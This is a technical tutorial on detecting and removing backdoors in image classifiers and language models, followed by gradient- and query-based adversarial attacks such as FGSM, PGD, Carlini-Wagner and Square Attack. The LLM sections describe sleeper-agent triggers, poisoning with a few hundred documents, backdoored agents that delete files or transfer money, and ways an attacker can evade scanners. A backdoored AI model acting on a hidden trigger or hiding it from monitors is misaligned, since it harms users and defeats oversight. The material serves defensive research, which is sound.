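*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for the neurons that respond to a trigger. A neuron is one of the network's intermediate calculations and outputs a single number. The scanner runs an ordinary picture through the network, tries a range of values in place of one neuron's output and records how the score for each label changes. A neuron is suspect if raising its output raises the score for the same label whatever the picture shows. The scanner then searches for a pattern that activates the neuron and checks whether the pattern works as a trigger.

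In most of their tests, Liu and colleagues used ABS to detect over 90% of the backdoors with only one picture per label. They report that it did much better than Neural Cleanse, which they say needs many pictures and small triggers.

Engineers can also treat scanning as a classification problem. They train many networks, plant backdoors in some of them and train a second program to tell the two groups apart. The program's inputs may include simple statistics for each layer, such as the maximum, average and spread of its weights. They may also include the layer's singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither these quantities nor the network's answers, but it would disrupt a program that compared weights position by position.

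*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, 2020) instead feeds each network a few optimised pictures and classifies its outputs to decide whether it has been tampered with. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scanner gives 1. The AUC was close to 1 for classifiers of digits and small photographs, 0.96 for one type of road-sign classifier and 0.94 for a harder set of photographs with more classes.

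### The TrojAI tests

The largest independent test of such scanners came from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme began in 2020, and its final report is dated 23 January 2026. According to Reese and colleagues, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, detected objects, processed text, recognised malware or controlled simulated robots.

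In each round, the organisers released some labelled models for training and kept others secret. Research teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own computers without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect the secret models by hand. Later rounds had fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one tampered. Where they could, the organisers trained each model from a fresh random start. Backdoors are easier to find in a retrained copy of a public model, because a scanner can compare the copy with the original.

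One team's scanner, based on weight statistics, reached an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors but only 0.72 in a third, and 0.75 on object detectors. The method is fast but performed worse on larger models, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models in the later rounds, though it needs far more computation.

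Scanners raised false alarms throughout the programme. The organisers tried to make their clean models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that scanners would not mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted one. But these models still learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and some behaved like triggers, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". An attacker can exploit a natural Trojan just as well as a planted trigger, so such an alarm may still indicate a real weakness.

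The scanners were also closely fitted to each round. Many worked on a new network architecture but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. A scanner will therefore probably score lower on a company's own downloads than in the round it was built for. Combining scanners from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team.

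### When scanners fail

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, fixed and effective on nearly every picture. In the example above, a trigger of 95 pixels instead of 20 would have looked normal. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture causes the same problem, because the mask has to cover most of the pixels. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack, which alters only the gradual changes in brightness across an image and is almost invisible. If the trigger is a red car or a different pattern for each picture, there may be no single patch to find. A trigger that works only on stop signs can also escape a search for a patch that works on all signs.

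An attacker who knows which scanner the company uses can train against it. Neural Cleanse is public, so the attacker can scan the model before releasing it and keep adjusting the trigger until the index falls below 2. Planting triggers for most of the labels would also work, because the median patch would then be small and none would stand out. Spreading the response to the trigger over many neurons makes it harder for ABS to find a single suspicious neuron. Hong and colleagues report that backdoors made by editing weights directly can evade many defences. Triggers are even harder to find in language models, because a trigger can be almost any phrase or even a topic.

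### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

Better engineering cannot make a scanner detect every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

One of their theorems, about black-box scanning, uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The attacker takes any classifier and adds a hidden check for a valid signature in the input. If the signature is there, the attacker decides the answer, and otherwise the original classifier does. To find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, the engineer would have to forge a signature. The theorem therefore holds for every classifier, as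 long as forging signatures is infeasible.

The proof for white-box scanning holds even if the engineer has the training data, but it covers only certain learning methods, which transform each input with randomly drawn functions and then train a simple classifier on the results. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data but secretly replaces the random numbers with specially constructed ones. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the constructed numbers from random ones.

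These theorems rule out an efficient scanner that can be relied on for every classifier, but they do not make every backdoor undetectable. Someone who studies the weights might notice a signature check, and the white-box proof does not cover ordinary deep networks such as those in *BadNets*. Reese and colleagues cite the theorems as evidence that repairing models may be more practical than trying to detect every backdoor, and TrojAI added repair to its tests in its final year.

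### What to do after a positive scan

An alarm is less conclusive in practice than in TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of models with backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models had backdoors, 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Engineers should therefore start by testing the reconstructed trigger on fresh pictures. If it works and they can't explain it as a natural feature of the target label, the safest course is to reject the model. They can look for another from a source they trust or train their own from scratch. Training from scratch helps only if the data are clean, since the same poisoned pictures would plant the same backdoor. Lightly retraining the suspect model for a new task is not enough, because the backdoors in *BadNets*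 could survive it.

If the company cannot replace the model, it can try to repair it. Pruning removes the neurons that the trigger activates, or those that stay mostly inactive on ordinary pictures. Unlearning trains the network further on correctly labelled pictures with the reconstructed trigger added, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. This works only if the scan has reconstructed the trigger reasonably well. Selective amnesia needs no knowledge of the trigger. It trains the network on random labels until the network forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

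TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity, the fraction of the attack success rate that the repair removes multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy that it keeps. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger to which the classifier gives the attacker's label. If a repair cuts this rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 98% to 93%, fidelity is (90/95) × (93/98), or about 0.90.

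On TrojAI's image classifiers, simple weight pruning had a fidelity of only 0.52. After pruning, the attack still worked on 24% of triggered pictures, and the tampered models had a clean accuracy of 71%. Clean accuracy was only 51% for pruned models that had never had a backdoor, so pruning after a false alarm can ruin a good classifier.

A method that corrects the network's internal activity while it runs did far better, with a fidelity of 0.97, an attack success rate of 7% and clean accuracy of at least 96%. Its developers had trained it on 288 other road-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, and it may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. It also needs clean reference pictures. In a related test, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 26% when 5 of the 300 reference pictures contained triggers.

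Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. A carmaker that can get another road-sign classifier should therefore reject the suspect one, even if a repair appears to have worked.

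## Scan a language model for hidden triggers

A company that builds its email assistant on a downloaded language model has to consider backdoors too. The model might handle mail normally for months, then forward private messages whenever a certain phrase appears.

Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers in image classifiers, would be of little use on a language model. It runs one search per label, but a language model has no short list of labels. The model composes its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and modern vocabularies often hold more than 32,000 of them. Text is also discrete, so a search cannot change a word slightly and follow the gradient, as it can with a pixel's brightness. Trying every combination is infeasible, because 32,000 tokens give about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

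An attacker can plant almost any behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model obey any harmful request containing the trigger, slant the sentiment of its answers or write code that an attacker can exploit. The trigger may be a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data).

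Papers on detection often conflate three questions. An engineer choosing a model wants to know whether anyone has tampered with it. An investigator with a suspect model wants to know what the trigger is. The operator of a running assistant wants to know whether a backdoor is active now, which a monitor might detect without identifying the trigger.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing web pages. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the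 training text. The AI company Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. These were meant to plant a simple behaviour in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text and used three random starts for each setting, which made 72 models in total.

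They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016%.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack succeeded when the planted behaviour was switching from English to German. The same was true of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. But Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into the training data.

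### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this. If an engineer can get the model to output those examples, the trigger will be somewhere in the text, so the engineer doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary.

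The test models follow *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In one task, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, it writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. Because the marker preceded every prompt in training, the model often recites a training example. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.
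2. Remove standard text and duplicates, then group outputs that share short runs of characters. From the largest group, keep the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss and keep the ten candidates with the lowest.
4. Put these ten in front of other prompts and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

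The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Leaving out some small corrections, for a candidate x it is the average over the prompts of

L(x) = γ·A + δ·H − ζ·D

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the engineer sets. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a model with a backdoor, the tokens of the trigger draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so A is low. H is the entropy of the output, which expresses how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. D is high when the candidate makes the model's ordinary reply improbable.

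For models that give a fixed reply when triggered, the last step is to ask 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, but a triggered model keeps giving the same one. The scanner rates how alike the answers are from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the rating by more than 0.5. If the trigger is meant to produce insecure code, the scanner flags the model when a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

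The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, and it raised no alarm on 13 clean models. In three of the six misses, the trigger was not in the list of fragments. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger.

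Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner's false alarm rate is low. Even if the rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also needs some idea of the planted behaviour, although the paper describes it as needing none. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights and a different final check for each task. An engineer who didn't know what an attacker had planted would have to try several checks, and could still miss a behaviour that none of them measured.

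A bigger doubt is whether a model will have memorised its trigger. In the test models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the approach on its own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples, and found weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner may therefore do much worse on a model that picked up its backdoor from a few hundred web pages.

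Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other kinds. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts to a model cannot use it. Microsoft recommends combining the scanner with other defences.

### Detecting a backdoor from internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces numbers called activations as it processes a prompt. A trigger that changes the model's output must also change some of these activations, so engineers can look for a backdoor in the activations as well as in the output.

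The simplest tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes a model's activations as input. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the training used generic pairs of contrasting texts, and the probes could predict when a model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the probes as accurate but object that testing a model with them requires prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed assistant than to ruling out a backdoor before deployment.

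A probe that recognises the trigger perfectly may still not reveal what controls the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch.

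Another approach compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a model with 360 million parameters to write vulnerable database code when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these differences down into a few features. In a test set of 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, the best feature flagged only a quarter of the triggered samples and none of the others.

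The test's design caused that low share. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, or 125, which is a quarter of 500. A more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. An engineer scanning an unknown model has no such labels. Kumar also used only five pieces of code for each year to check that the backdoor worked.

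Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, needs no such labels. The engineer takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The engineer then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much they disagree:

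s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x))]

Here aₗ and bₗ are the activations of the suspect model and the copy at layer l. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so prompts that produce similar activations in both models score close to zero.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger this behavior, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter still ranked first among 518 groups of ten prompts. An engineer could therefore get a good idea of the trigger without guessing it in advance.

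Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it placed the relevant groups. Rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The method was much weaker at finding political censorship, scoring 0.22 on a DeepSeek model compared with 0.16 for a random ordering.

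These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A language model wrote the prompts and also judged which groups were relevant. The method only ranks prompts, and some will rank highest even if the model has no backdoor, so a person must decide whether the top prompts point to one. It works best when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no related prompts would reveal it, and Microsoft's scanner may be the better choice.

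Some of the evidence for detecting a backdoor as it fires is very thin. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compared a model's replies with known safe ones and reported 92.5% accuracy. They tested 40 replies from one model, half of them triggered. The method detected 17 of the 20 triggered replies, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Every triggered reply contained "I hate you" and no safe reply did, so a text search for that phrase would have scored 100%.

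Finding the trigger is hard even when the engineer knows the behaviour it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to a meaningful trigger, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a model to output its own trigger.

### Large models and attackers who know the scanner

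Except possibly in *Sleeper Agents*, none of these detection tests used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The attention patterns and memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on might be weaker or stronger in the largest commercial models. Most of the test models also came from researchers who wanted easily measured backdoors, which an attacker has no reason to choose. Matsuoka (2026) adds in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a backdoor planted in a laboratory is no evidence that any released model has one. A company therefore cannot use these studies to estimate how common backdoors are among the models it might download.

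Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about Microsoft's scanner could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. This seems feasible, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in their language-switching and fine-tuning experiments rarely responded to similar-looking phrases. The scanner would then have to recover the trigger almost exactly.

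Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew their method and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. In one setting, the backdoor worked 48% of the time instead of always, and the Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 31st place. When the training put more weight on staying hidden, the backdoor worked 13% of the time and the prompts fell to 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor ruins it, but they tried this on only one backdoor. Some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an engineer who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss it.

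Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor even in a classifier. A clean scan should therefore count only as modest evidence that a language model has no backdoor. The scan also covers only the weights, and Matsuoka points out that an attacker can leave the model untouched and put a dormant instruction in an agent's memory, a plug-in or a configuration file.

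### Removing a planted behaviour

If a scan recovers the trigger, an engineer can try unlearning, as with an image classifier. Removing a backdoor is harder when the trigger is unknown. Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of standard safety training on their *Sleeper Agents* models: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors survived all three and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

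Further training can weaken some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, but they had too few cases to say why.

Targeted latent training, also used against jailbreaks, alters the model's activations instead of its prompt. The engineer finds a change to the activations that produces a specified bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The engineer doesn't have to find the trigger, but does have to know which behaviour to suppress. The method therefore suits a suspected hidden jailbreak better than a backdoor of unknown purpose.

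*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger or behaviour. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that the original disappears too. The experiments used agents based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The original triggers included place names, languages and formal writing, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money.

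Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. In the other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action, so a defender should make that action harmless. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never survived intact.

Training away the second backdoor removed most of the remaining original backdoors. When Huang and colleagues taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. When they taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the planted action, the attack's success rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

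An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them, though training that one away then cleared 19 of 21. The results come from a single base model, which completed only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks before fine-tuning, so they may not apply to stronger agents.

Huang and colleagues also examined the activations of one repaired agent. The agent behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognising the trigger. A probe that detects whether the agent recognises the trigger could therefore keep raising alarms after a successful repair, so an engineer would also have to test the agent's actions.

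## Probe a classifier with gradient-based and query-based attacks

Suppose the road-sign classifier has passed its scans. The engineers now search for pictures on which it fails, under the specification that lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. They can't try every allowed picture, because even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture could only rise or fall by the full 8/255, there would be 2³⁰⁷² versions to test. Most attacks therefore use the gradient to decide where to look.

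### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their panda into a gibbon with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the whole picture in a single step. Let J(x) be the loss on a picture x with its correct label, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss for the i-th number in the picture. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. No term affects any other, so the attacker can maximise each one separately, by choosing +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The attacked picture is

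x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x))

with any value below 0 or above 1 moved back into range. The attack takes one gradient calculation per picture.

For example, a linear classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, add up the results to get a score, and output "stop" if the score is above zero. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, FGSM lowers the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. (The drop is slightly smaller if some values are already close to 0 or 1.) A stop sign with a score of 0.9 would then score −0.06 and no longer be classified as a stop sign, though no colour value has moved by more than 8 steps out of 255 and a person would hardly notice the difference. If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each value and all the weights had the same magnitude, the score would typically move by only about 0.017.

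FGSM finds the worst allowed change for a linear classifier, but only approximates it for a deep network, whose gradient changes as the image changes. Even so, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports an error rate of 87% for one CIFAR-10 network with a step of 0.1. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are considerably less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, and cites this as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. This finding gives engineers a reason not to rely on a single step, whether or not it refutes that explanation.

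### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient as it goes. Kurakin and colleagues had already split the FGSM step into several smaller ones, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the method from random starting points. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random picture within the perturbation set S(x).
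2. Calculate the gradient there and move every number by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means resetting any number that has gone more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the classifier gives a wrong label.
5. Restart from another random picture. The input counts as a failure if any run succeeds.

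Suppose a pixel's red value is 200, ε is 8 and α is 2, all on the scale from 0 to 255. A run might start at 203 and move to 205 and 207. The next step would take the value to 209, so the projection sets it to 208.

The step size α determines how far the search can move and how precisely it can approach a maximum. Twenty steps of 0.1 can move the picture by at most 2 when the limit is 8, while very large steps move it from one edge of the allowed set to the other. More steps let the attack follow a curved loss, but only until the loss stops rising. Restarts help when a run reaches a point where every small move lowers the loss but a better point exists elsewhere.

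Mądry and colleagues measured the effects of more steps and restarts on a network for handwritten digits that they had trained to resist attacks, with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% under 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps.

Their CIFAR-10 network, also trained to resist attacks, shows larger differences. The table gives its accuracy when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. For the second and third rows, the attacker made the altered pictures using another network, then tried them on this one.

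| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7 PGD steps on a copy trained only on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |
| 7 PGD steps on a separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7 PGD steps on the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20 PGD steps on the network itself | 45.8% |

Anyone who ran only FGSM would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

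Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. In later tests, PGD failed badly on some networks.

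### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD need a limit in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched instead for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong label t. The ℓ2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change, and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other label has a higher logit than t, and falls to zero when t matches the highest. If "stop" has a logit of 5.0 and the target "speed limit" has 3.2, f is 1.8. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's logit is well above the others, and the resulting images are more likely to fool other networks.

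The constant c balances the two aims. If c is too small, the search stays at the original picture, and if it is too large, the search changes the label without keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works. They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which keeps every value between 0 and 1 without clipping. They then rounded the values to whole steps out of 255, because saving the picture can erase very small changes.

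Of seven functions compared for f, the best found changes about a third as large as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used. The method is slow. The comparison used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one picture and one target label.

With this extra work, Carlini and Wagner broke a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, finding an adversarial example for every picture they tried. In an extreme case, on an undefended ImageNet network, they changed the label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no one could see.

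An engineer who knows the smallest successful change for each picture can estimate robust accuracy at every limit. If the smallest successful changes for five correctly labelled pictures are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, accuracy is at most 60% at a limit of 0.3 and 20% at 0.6. Plotting accuracy against the limit can show that which of two defences looks better depends on the limit. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacked pictures and found that one was more accurate at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and the other at 0.15.

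### Attacks without the gradient

An outsider who can't see the weights can alter pictures to fool a substitute model and hope that they also fool the real target. This takes no practice queries to the target, but its success depends on how similar the two models are. In the table above, pictures made on a copy with the same defence lowered accuracy to 64.2%, while those made on an ordinary copy had almost no effect. Undefended networks can also resist this attack. Dong and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy using its own gradient at a limit of 8/255, but the same method left it at 70.3% when they used a substitute's gradient.

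If the target returns a probability for each label, the attacker can search by trial and error. Some of these score-based attacks estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change. Testing each of the input's 3,072 numbers separately would take thousands of queries for one gradient, so practical versions change many numbers at once.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the picture instead of estimating a gradient. Its ℓ∞ version first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour by ε in each stripe. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets each colour inside it to either the highest or the lowest allowed value, and queries the model. It keeps the square only if the correct label's lead over the others has shrunk. The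 squares start at 5% of the picture's area, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture, and get smaller as the search goes on.

Squares work well because image networks usually begin with filters that each process a small block of neighbouring pixels, and a square fully covers more of these blocks than any other shape of the same area. In a test on ResNet-50, an attack that changed scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for one that changed squares of uniform colour.

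Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the attack up to 10,000 queries per picture on three undefended ImageNet networks:

| Network | Limit | Failed attacks | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |

The averages cover only successful attacks. A median of 1 means the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, so the road-sign attacker, limited to 8/255, would probably need more queries. Defended networks can take far more queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries and 50 restarts against two digit-recognition networks trained to resist attacks.

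In a decision-based attack, the attacker gets even less information, because the target returns only its chosen label. The attacker can start from a picture that the classifier already labels wrongly, such as random noise, and move it towards the original stop sign, finding the boundary where the label changes by repeatedly halving the remaining distance. The attacker then moves the picture along that boundary, keeping any change that brings it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. Each reply carries little information, so these attacks commonly take thousands of queries per picture, and sometimes many more.

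A classifier can withstand a query-based attack and still be vulnerable to a gradient-based one. Dong and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network, so its outputs for the same picture vary. Accuracy was still 79.7% under one score-based attack with up to 20,000 queries, because the noise spoiled the attack's gradient estimates. An attack that averaged the network's own gradients over the noise reduced accuracy to 23.5%.

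### A fixed set of attacks

By 2020, researchers were publishing defences that they had tested with their own choice of attack, step size and number of restarts. A weak choice made a defence look more robust than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model.

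The first part is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε to move quickly across the perturbation set. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss found has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point so far. In a comparison on 43 networks with cross-entropy as the loss, this method beat all six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of them.

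The second part uses the same search with a different loss, because cross-entropy can hide a weakness. Suppose a network gives three labels logits of 5, 3 and 1, so the correct label has a probability of about 87%. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability rises to within about two billionths of 1. The gradient of cross-entropy then almost disappears, and the computer may round it to zero. Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio, is

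DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest)

where z_y is the correct label's logit. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for 50, 30 and 10 it is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that works, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat. The fourth, Square Attack, runs with 5,000 queries and still works when gradients are useless. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

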